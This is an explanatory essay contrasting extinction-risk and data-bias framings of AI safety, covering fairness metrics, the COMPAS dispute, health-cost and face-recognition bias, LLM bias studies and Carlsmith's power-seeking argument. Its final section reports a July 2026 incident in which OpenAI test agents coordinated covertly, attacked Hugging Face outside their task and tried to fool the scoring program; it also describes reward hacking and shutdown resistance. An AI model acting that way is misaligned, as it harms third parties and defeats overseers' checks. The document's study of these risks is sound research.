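# Extinction risk and data bias as two framings of AI safety

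## The two framings and where they came from

AI safety is research on making capable AI systems reliable and keeping them under human control. The term's scope is disputed. In the existential-risk framing, AI safety is chiefly about preventing human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In the bias-and-fairness framing, the main problem with AI is that systems already in use treat people unequally or unjustly. Most researchers who start from bias and fairness work in the neighbouring field of AI ethics, which also studies accountability, transparency and the social effects of AI.

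A face-recognition system that misidentifies darker-skinned women more often than anyone else harms particular people, such as a woman whom an automatic border gate turns away or whom the police wrongly match to a photograph. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru measured a similar pattern in commercial face-analysis software in 2018. Anyone with a suitable set of test pictures can count the errors, so there is little doubt that the harm exists. Some of the harm is reversible, because the owner can withdraw or retrain the system, but a night spent in a cell is not. Proposed remedies include better training photographs, separate testing for each group, a right of appeal, and giving up face recognition altogether.

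The extinction framing concerns cases such as an AI agent, a system that acts by itself over many steps, whose makers gave it a goal slightly different from the one they meant and cannot stop it. The mathematician Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, gives the usual reason this might happen. A capable enough system could work out that it will not reach its goal if somebody switches it off, so resisting shutdown would serve almost any goal it had. If the system were also powerful enough to prevail, the harm would fall on everyone alive, and no later generation would exist to repair it. Nothing on that scale has happened, and researchers disagree widely about how likely it is. The proposed remedies are research into the goals of AI systems, ways of restraining them, and slower development.

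*Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend, and *misalignment* is a failure to do so. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their interests.

### Data and objectives

A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a program runs examples through the model, scores the output against an objective (a formula for how good or bad an output is), shifts the numbers slightly to improve the score, and repeats this a huge number of times. For face recognition, the examples are photographs labelled with the person's identity. For a language model, they are text, and the task is to predict a word or part of a word from the text around it. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) lists GPT-3, a language model that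 OpenAI released in 2020, with 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes of training text. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, and the training program uses a numerical reward for how well things turned out instead of labelled answers.

Developers choose the data and the objective rather than writing a model's behaviour line by line, and either choice can cause problems. *Training-data bias* is a skew in the examples or labels that makes a system err more often, or more harmfully, for some groups. *Dataset curation* means choosing, documenting, filtering, relabelling or rebalancing the data. A badly chosen objective is a different kind of fault, because a model trained on excellent data can still learn to do the wrong thing.

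### From superintelligence to the extinction statement

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both wrote about machines far more intelligent than people. Bostrom, a philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, held that the possible outcomes, good and bad, were so extreme that alignment research had to come before such machines were built. Yudkowsky concludes that any superintelligence built with current methods will be uncontrollable and will cause human extinction.

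Roytburg and Miller also credit much of the field's direction to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Its adherents often reason by *expected value*, which is calculated by multiplying the size of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. By this measure, a small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh a smaller loss that is certain.

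In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) turned the general worry into problems that machine-learning researchers could run experiments on. The six worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, meaning cases where a designer had one task in mind but the finished system did something harmful and unexpected. Their running example was an office-cleaning robot.

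Some accidents come from a wrong objective. A cleaning robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster (a negative side effect), or cover a mess with something it cannot see through so that it detects no mess (reward hacking). In other cases the designer can recognise good behaviour but cannot check it often enough. The robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but keep a phone, and it cannot ask the staff about every object. Amodei and colleagues called this the problem of scalable oversight. The remaining accidents come from the learning process. The robot might put a wet mop into an electrical socket while trying out mopping strategies (unsafe exploration), or it might use habits learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

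*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* does not fit easily into a history that starts with Bostrom. Amodei and colleagues wrote that accidents can be discussed productively without extreme scenarios, which can lead to imprecise speculation. They placed Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute in a "futurist community" that had not focused much on modern machine learning. They also strongly supported work on fairness and privacy, and expected it to overlap with their own. They listed "insufficient or poorly curated training data" among the causes of accidents, so dataset curation was part of the technical safety agenda in 2016, although the concern was accidents in general rather than injustice in particular.

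Later researchers tested the scheme against real deployments. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) takes three of the 2016 problems, matches each to a deployment that fits its definition, and looks for aspects of the case that the existing frameworks handle poorly.

Researchers were slow to include extinction in technical agendas. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) states that its authors knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. Much of the thinking on the subject was still informal.

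That changed publicly in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most advanced systems for at least six months. According to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, researchers who also worked on the social risks of AI objected that the letter gave disproportionate attention to speculative dangers and disregarded harms the industry was already causing. The general form of their complaint is the *distraction hypothesis*, the claim that concern about extinction from AI takes attention or resources away from present harms.

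The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May, is much shorter. Its single sentence states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and groups that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Two of the signatories, John Schulman and Amodei, by then head of Anthropic, had co-written the 2016 paper that set extreme scenarios aside. No leader from Meta signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The release called it crucial to address the damage that AI was already doing. In it, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, gave malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as examples of immediate risk, but not discrimination.

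The sentence contains no mechanism, probability or date, so people with quite different views of the danger could sign it. One signatory, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, later gave the name *accumulative risk* to the possibility that many smaller AI harms erode a society's resilience until it can fail on a large scale. This is very different from Bostrom's scenario of a single runaway machine.

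### From fairness research to "Stochastic Parrots"

*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces some of the distant roots of both AI ethics and AI safety to the ethics of technology, safety engineering, and science and technology studies, a discipline that examines how technologies and societies shape one another. It dates both as formal fields from the mid-2010s, when organisations began to use AI in earnest. Roytburg and Miller describe a growing "schism" between them, although in their own sketch the two have different founders and largely different parent disciplines. For AI ethics, they list those disciplines as critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies.

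Another source was civil-rights law. Among the work on fairness, Amodei and colleagues cite a 2016 paper on hiring by algorithm that has "disparate impact" in its title. The phrase is a term in American law for the effect of a rule that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group.

These origins shaped what each field looks for when a system does harm. Safety researchers, as Roytburg and Miller describe them, often trace the harm to a badly specified objective. Ethics researchers are more likely to trace it to institutions that carry old inequalities into new software, and to ask whose interests the objective served. Specifying the objective better does not answer that question, so many of their remedies involve regulation, outside oversight, or giving the people a system affects a say in its design.

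The field acquired its two main venues in 2018, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). "Stochastic Parrots" appeared at FAccT in March 2021. In it, Bender and colleagues asked whether language models could be too big, beginning with the energy they consume. They cited an estimate that one training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about five tonnes a year for an average person. That procedure is a poor guide to ordinary training because it included an automated search over model designs. The same paper puts the energy for one training run of BERT, a smaller language model, at about that of a flight across America. It also argued that the environmental harm falls on people the models don't serve. People in the Maldives, for example, stand to lose their country to rising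 seas, but nobody was building comparable models in their language, Dhivehi.

The paper's longest-lived argument is about data. Bender and colleagues argued that even a huge collection of web text does not represent everyone, because access to the internet is uneven, the software that gathers the text reaches some discussions and not others, and later filtering removes still more. At each step, the views of people who are already dominant are more likely to survive, and a model trained on what remains reproduces its stereotypes. They recommended that developers budget for curation from the start and build no dataset larger than they can properly document. They also argued that language models handle the form of language without understanding it, which is why the title calls them parrots, and that readers supply the meaning themselves.

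By the time the paper came out, Gebru had left her job as a researcher at Google, and accounts of whether she resigned still conflict. She says that the company fired her in December 2020, after she wrote to an internal mailing list that it paid lip service to diversity. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that she had offered to resign and the company had accepted, Fortune (2020) reported. Both sides connect her departure with Google's request that she withdraw the paper. Dean maintained that the draft "didn't meet our bar for publication" and that Gebru had set conditions for staying, according to The Next Web. More than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other supporters signed a letter of protest, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). The dispute was over who decides what a company's researchers may publish about its technology, which better dataset curation would not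 have settled.

### What each field covers

AI ethics covers much more than skewed datasets. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) identified 60 categories of risk in the 1,775 papers that FAccT and AIES had published by July 2025. These include bias in automated decisions, emotional over-reliance on AI, and the abuse of crowdworkers, who label data online for low pay. The literature also covers facial recognition, management by algorithm, data collection without consent, and decisions without appeal, topics that hardly appear in safety research.

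Bender's recent work has the same breadth. Bender (2026), in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, lists "ghost work", the hidden human labour behind apparently automatic systems, and calls on scholars to speak up about exploitative labour practices and environmental damage. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* groups such critics as "reformers" and gives their typical concerns as racist policing, software that marks down women's résumés, and the traumatic, low-paid work that contractors in Kenya did for OpenAI. Better data might help with the résumé software, but it would do little for the contractors.

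Published research also doesn't support equating AI safety with extinction risk. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 papers, selected from nearly 2,800 candidates found by searching two large indexes of academic literature up to November 2023. It identifies eight types of risk. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, where models fail on corrupted or unusual inputs. The smallest dealt with "undesirable behavior", the category closest to loss of control, which includes work on whether an agent will accept correction and what happens if it can alter its own code.

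The method somewhat favours this result. The search terms included "robust", which brings in a lot of ordinary engineering, and the review left out online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. The review is good evidence of what researchers publish in journals and conferences, but weaker evidence of what motivates the people who call themselves the AI safety community.

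Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, draws the boundary differently. He characterises AI safety mainly by its focus on existential risk, and says AI ethics covers present-day issues such as bias, deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property and energy use, but he calls the difference mostly one of emphasis. He would also stop calling the two concerns "long-term" and "near-term". In 2020, a leading forecast put the median date for transformative AI three decades away; by 2024, when he wrote, many estimates had fallen below ten years.

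Häggström thinks the most important question in the quarrel is whether existential risk from AI is real. If it is "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", as the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker has called it, there is a strong case for moving resources elsewhere, but if it is real, attempts to silence discussion of it are a serious mistake. He adds a third party, the accelerationists, who fear above all that caution and regulation will slow AI down, and he regards ethics and safety researchers as natural allies against them. The critic Émile Torres instead groups safety advocates with accelerationists, as heirs to the same techno-optimist movements. The alliances were different again at a public debate in June 2023, when Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts among the ethicists, joined the accelerationist Yann LeCun in arguing that AI posed no existential threat, against Bengio and the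 physicist Max Tegmark.

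## How biased data produces unfair decisions, and what curation can fix

A model can only learn from the examples its developers collected, so unfair decisions often begin with who is missing from them. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) examined two standard sets of photographs for testing face software and sorted the people in them by skin type, using dermatologists' six-point scale. Lighter-skinned people made up 86.2% of one set, Adience, and 79.6% of the other, IJB-A, although the US government had built IJB-A to be geographically diverse. Lighter-skinned men made up 59.4% of IJB-A, and darker-skinned women 4.4%.

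Because training usually rewards average accuracy, a skewed sample produces skewed errors. Suppose a developer trains a face system on people in IJB-A's proportions, and it gets a third of the darker-skinned women wrong and everyone else right. Its accuracy is still about 98.5%, so a developer who looks only at the average will not notice the problem. A change that fixed all of those errors but caused errors for one in forty lighter-skinned men would slightly lower the average, so training would discourage it.

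To compare accuracy across groups, Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced test from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. Overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%. Error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but ranged from 20.8% (Microsoft) to 34.7% (IBM) for darker-skinned women. Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the people tested but accounted for more than 60% of each product's mistakes.

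The study measured gender labelling rather than identification, so its figures are not rates of false arrest. The cause of the errors is also inferred, because none of the companies' documentation specified the training data. Buolamwini and Gebru ruled out one rival explanation, that the African parliaments published worse photographs. The South African portraits were of good and consistent quality, and everyone Microsoft's software mislabelled in them was a darker-skinned woman. Skin tone alone doesn't explain the pattern, since Face++ was most accurate on darker-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that the training photographs may have contained too few examples of certain facial shapes or ways of presenting gender.

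All three companies had released new versions by the time Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), and the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, misclassified 31% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively.

When a score ranks people for scarce help, poor data can hurt a group less visibly. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that groups whose outcomes are harder to predict tend to get less extreme scores. A programme that takes only the highest scorers is then likely to take too few people from these groups.

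### Labels and proxies

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a case in which more examples would not have helped the patients. Many American health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses, and use commercial software to find them. The study examined the inputs and scores of one such product at a large academic hospital, together with the patients' later health records. Its main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score forward for the extra care. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

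The software predicted how much a patient would cost, and its developers used cost as a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in, for how much care the patient needed. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients, and the software accurately predicted lower costs for them. NIHCM's *Research Insights* describes how researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff for extra help with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

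*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) classes this as a mismatch between target and proxy rather than model bias in the conventional sense, and adds that the software would have passed a standard validity check. That diagnosis seems right. The mistake was using cost as the proxy, and cleaning the cost records would not have fixed it because they contained no errors.

Labels for crime have a related defect. A tool that forecasts whether a defendant will reoffend has only arrests to learn from, and many offenders never get caught. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI figures showing that American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose that half of the people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch 80% of the offenders in the first group and 60% in the second. The records will show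 reoffending rates of 40% and 30%. A model that fits these records perfectly will rate the first group as more dangerous, and more data of the same kind will reduce random error in its estimates without correcting this bias. Checking the model against the same arrests won't reveal the bias either.

Deleting race from the data rarely makes decisions fair, though it is a common first idea. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus discuss it in a 2020 article that Stoyanovich and Wood assign to their students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. A parole tool that ignores ethnic origin can still use the number of previous offences, and that number may reflect biased policing or the pressure to accept a plea bargain. Almost every useful variable has similar problems, so researchers can end up choosing between biased data and no data.

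Once a system is deployed, its decisions can skew the data used for the next round of training. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but by chance one had 60 recorded arrests last year and the other had 40. If the police divide their patrols in that proportion, and arrests are proportional to patrols, next year's figures will again be 60 and 40, which will seem to confirm the plan. If they send every patrol to the district with more arrests, the other will have no recorded arrests at all. Lenders have a less visible version of this problem, because they never find out whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

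### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a set of risk scores that the company Northpointe sold to American courts. The scores run from 1 to 10 and were based on 137 questions. According to the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, Northpointe disclosed that education and employment affected the scores but kept the calculation secret. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

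In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) used county records to check whether people scored in 2013 and 2014 faced a new charge within two years. They compared errors for 7,214 defendants, counting any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of non-reoffenders with a higher-risk score | 45% | 23% |
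| Share of reoffenders with a low-risk score | 28% | 48% |
| Share of higher-risk defendants who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the top two rows that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe cited the bottom row to argue that a higher-risk score meant nearly the same thing whatever the defendant's race. Both had the arithmetic right but used different definitions of fairness.

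A later reanalysis, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found that a mistake in how the reporters built their dataset had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The correction changes the bottom row of the table but has little effect on the error rates that ProPublica's charge depended on.

### Three measures and why they conflict

Let Y = 1 mean that a person has the property being predicted, such as going on to reoffend, and let Ŷ = 1 mean that the classifier flags them. A and B are two groups, and P(X | Z) is the probability of X among people for whom Z is true.

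*Demographic parity* requires the classifier to flag the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | B)

*Equalised odds* requires equal error rates, so it compares people whose true outcomes are the same:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, B) and P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, B)

The left-hand equation compares *true-positive rates* (TPR) and the right-hand one *false-positive rates* (FPR). ProPublica's complaint was a failure of equalised odds.

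*Predictive parity*, Northpointe's standard, requires a flag to be equally reliable in each group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, B)

The quantity on each side is the *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of flagged people who really have the property.

Two hypothetical groups each have 1,000 people. Half of Group A have the property being predicted (a *base rate* of 50%), as do a fifth of Group B. A classifier has a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.2 in both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds. In Group A, it correctly flags 400 of the 500 people with the property and wrongly flags 100 of the 500 without it, so 80% of its flags are correct. In Group B, it correctly flags 160 of 200 and wrongly flags 160 of 800, so only 50% of its flags are correct. The classifier also fails demographic parity, because it flags 50% of Group A and 32% of Group B.

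If the flag meant a job offer, that last gap would matter under American employment guidelines. Kusner and Loftus explain that the usual rule of thumb is for any group's acceptance rate to be at least 80% of the most successful group's, but here the ratio is 64%.

Better engineering could not remove the conflict in general. Write p for a group's base rate and N for its size. The number of true positives is TPR × p × N, and the number of false positives is FPR × (1 − p) × N. By the definition of PPV, false positives divided by true positives equals (1 − PPV)/PPV. Putting the two expressions into that ratio and rearranging gives the formula that Chouldechova used:

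FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If both groups have a PPV of 0.8 and a TPR of 0.8, the formula gives a false-positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 for Group A. For Group B, where p/(1 − p) is 0.25, it gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. The classifier is therefore four times as likely to wrongly flag someone without the property in Group A as in Group B. When base rates differ, a classifier can have equal PPVs and equal error rates across groups only if it makes no false positives.

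Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They required calibration, meaning that about 30% of the people in each group who score 30% have the predicted outcome. They also required that people with the same true outcome get the same average score in both groups. A method can meet both conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and even approximately meeting them requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof applies to any way of assigning scores, including a panel of human judges.

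In the Broward County data, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. Because these rates differed while the PPVs (the share of people with higher-risk scores who reoffended) were close, the error rates had to differ too. The gap in error rates that ProPublica found is therefore not enough by itself to show that Northpointe trained on skewed data. Criminal history doesn't fully explain the gap either. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants had 2.6 times the odds of a higher-risk score compared with White defendants, and 1.72 times after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

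### What the remedies can do

One remedy that starts with the data is the *datasheet*, which Gebru and several colleagues proposed in 2018 for every dataset. It records why the dataset was made, whom it covers, how the data were collected and what the dataset is suitable for. A buyer could have learned from a datasheet for IJB-A that fewer than one person in twenty in it was a darker-skinned woman. But a datasheet doesn't change the model unless somebody acts on it, and a company that regards its training data as a trade secret may not publish one.

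Developers can *rebalance* a dataset by collecting more examples of a neglected group or by giving each example from that group more weight in training. This suits the problem Buolamwini and Gebru suspected. New photographs work better than extra weight, since counting the same few faces many times adds no information about missing faces. However, rebalancing does not correct a wrong label. With more Black patients in its data, the health software might have predicted their costs more precisely, but it would still have underestimated their needs.

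The remedy for that kind of fault is *relabelling*, which can mean correcting individual labels or choosing a different outcome to predict. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) credits Obermeyer and colleagues with showing that predicting a more direct measure of medical need, instead of spending, improves both accuracy and equity. The hard part is spotting the bad label early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a method called AEquity on the same problem. The test used a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, labelled in turn with total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. The paper reports that this sample was enough to identify the outcome that minimised the bias.

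Switching to a better outcome measure works only if somebody recorded one. A hospital can count chronic conditions, although the count will miss undiagnosed conditions in people who rarely see a doctor. Crime data has no better column to switch to, because undetected crimes are not recorded.

Developers can also leave the data unchanged and add a fairness constraint to training. In a simple version, the program minimises the average error plus λ × |FPR_A − FPR_B|, where λ sets how heavily the gap between the two groups' false positive rates counts. The result depends on which gap the developer chooses to penalise, since the arithmetic above shows that they can't all be closed. A program can also shrink the gap without helping the worse-served group, by making more mistakes about the better-served one.

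*Adjusted thresholds* work after training, by setting a different cutoff score for each group. Chouldechova calculated from the COMPAS data that keeping PPVs equal while lowering the false-positive rate for Black defendants to the White level would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. Accepting slightly unequal PPVs would give a court many more options, and she thought this might be better in some cases. But with adjusted thresholds, two defendants with the same score can be treated differently because of their race, which is hard to defend in a courtroom and which the law may not allow.

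*Audits* compare a finished system's results across groups, and they have the best record of getting companies to act. But they depend on access to the system. Obermeyer and colleagues stress how unusual it was to have the inputs, objective and outcomes of a commercial product. Outside researchers normally lack this access, so they can document a disparity but only guess at its cause. An audit also reveals only the disparities it is designed to measure. Before *Gender Shades*, tests that broke down results by gender or by skin tone, but not both, could miss how badly the products did on darker-skinned women.

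### What clean data leaves open

Even with a perfect record of every crime in Broward County, the court would still have to choose between ProPublica's standard and Northpointe's, unless Black and white defendants turned out to reoffend at equal rates or the tool became infallible. A judge has reason to want Northpointe's standard, predictive parity, because it lets a score mean the same thing for everyone. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica sided with defendants whom the tool had wrongly marked as future criminals. The chance of such a mistake matters most to them, and it was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

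How much a false positive, meaning a high score for someone who would not have reoffended, matters depends on what the court does with the score. Chouldechova considered a rule that gives everyone with a high score the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average penalties of two groups then differ by the gap between the maximum and minimum penalties multiplied by the difference in the groups' false-positive rates. With penalties of zero or twelve months and ProPublica's figures, Black defendants in this category would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants. If a high score instead led to drug treatment or help with housing, a false positive would waste a little of that help, and the serious error would be to overlook someone who needed it. The same error rates would then support a different complaint.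 Chouldechova therefore treats fairness as a social and ethical concept that no statistic can settle alone.

Curating the data doesn't settle whether a system should be built at all. Kusner and Loftus argue that a more accurate model for predictive policing would leave many of the ethical concerns untouched and could hide deeper faults in how the police treat a neighbourhood. They regard it as a warning sign when ethnic origin influences nearly every piece of information a model uses. Face recognition raises the same issue. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation that found African Americans were more likely than others to be stopped by the police and subjected to a face-recognition search. Making the system equally accurate for all groups would reduce false matches, but it would not stop the police from searching African Americans more often.

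Withdrawing a tool has drawbacks too, because someone still has to decide whom to release. Judges can also be biased, and a judge is harder to test on 7,000 cases than a tool is. Chouldechova notes a large literature in which statistical instruments tend to be more accurate than professional judgment, and she warns against abandoning them because of bad headlines.

### Bias in large language models

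Tracing unfair decisions back to biased data is harder with general-purpose language models, because their developers did not train them on one employer's hiring decisions or one hospital's costs. Researchers have no single label to inspect, so they send a model the same case many times, changing only the person's name or description.

In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues had several widely used models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and Black men lower ones. The researchers estimated that this could change an applicant's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found larger gaps. When they added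 realistic details to the prompt, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black over White candidates and women over men. Both studies found a bias in favour of women, but they found opposite biases for Black men, so an employer can't assume that a model has the familiar human prejudices, or that a test with one prompt will predict its behaviour with another.

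In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), Mahmud Omar and colleagues ran a larger test on medical advice. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency-department cases, each in 32 versions with identical clinical details, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. For some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients, the models recommended a mental-health assessment six to seven times as often as doctors considered necessary. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as having a high income. Newer models have since replaced those in all three studies and may do better or worse. Written test cases also can't show how often a doctor or recruiter would have followed the advice.

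### One error, many people

All these measurements are possible because a biased model repeats the same kind of mistake. Buolamwini and Gebru found one such mistake with only 1,270 portraits, and Obermeyer and colleagues found another with the records of a single hospital. This repetition also makes a model easier to correct than people. A developer can choose a better label, retrain the model and rerun the test, but nobody can do that with thousands of doctors who each slightly underestimate their patients' pain.

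The drawback is that one mistake can reach many people before anyone looks for it. According to SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, the health-cost software alone reaches 70 million American patients a year, and Obermeyer and colleagues cite industry estimates of roughly 200 million for tools of that type. Hospitals that bought the same product had the same error, so a patient who moved from one to another might not have escaped it.

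## How AI systems might escape human control, and whether cleaner data would help

Nothing about the health-cost software made its mistake hard to correct once Obermeyer and colleagues had found it. The argument about loss of control concerns systems that would make correction hard. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contrasts such systems with a nuclear accident. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread, whereas a capable system with the wrong goal might work against the people trying to contain it.

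Joseph Carlsmith wrote his study at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has paid for research on AI risk. He laid the argument out so that readers could dispute it premise by premise. In simplified form, it runs as follows:

1. Developers will build AI systems that can plan and act over long periods, at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy.
2. Training rewards behaviour. It does not install a goal that the developers have chosen.
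3. A system can therefore learn a goal that differs from the intended one.
4. Most goals are easier to reach with money, computers, access and continued operation, so the system may seek these things.
5. The people overseeing the system may not notice the problem, or may not be able to correct it.
6. Failures of this kind could spread until people everywhere have permanently lost control.

A "goal" here means only an outcome that a system's plans reliably lead towards. The argument doesn't require the system to be conscious or to hate anyone.

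Carlsmith divided the steps a little differently and estimated the probability of each by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Carlsmith's premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Developers have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
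| Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently powerless | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Because the probabilities multiply, doubt about any one premise affects the total. A reader who lowers the third figure to 10% gets a total of 1.3%, and one who raises it to 80% gets about 10%. Carlsmith's low and high guesses gave totals between about 1% and 40%, and in 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He warned that people may treat linked premises as more independent than they are, and that most people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it. His total is the probability that humans permanently lose power, which could happen without extinction.

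### The July 2026 incident

Carlsmith had little direct evidence in 2021. Much of the evidence available now comes from an accident at OpenAI. In July 2026 the company was testing how well several of its models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran with fewer safeguards than its public products. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access.

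The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had turned a shared software service into a message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

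Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could have completed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board were from that group. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce any flag without doing the task, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they got it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring program worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the attack gained them nothing.

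Some observers thought OpenAI was presenting its own carelessness as a rebellion by the model. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some experts accused the company of wrongly blaming the technology. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* pointed out that OpenAI had prompted the model to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", and that a flaw in the test environment had let it reach the internet. Both points are fair, but the task was to attack an assigned program, not Hugging Face. METR found that some agents recognised in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of scope and joined the attack anyway. Others declined, and OpenAI quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

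METR's findings have limits too. It took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI, which could also redact the text. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents under investigation would have done something worse in other circumstances. The questions about training and severity matter most for extinction, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists both among those METR wants a full investigation to answer.

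### Whether the systems are capable enough

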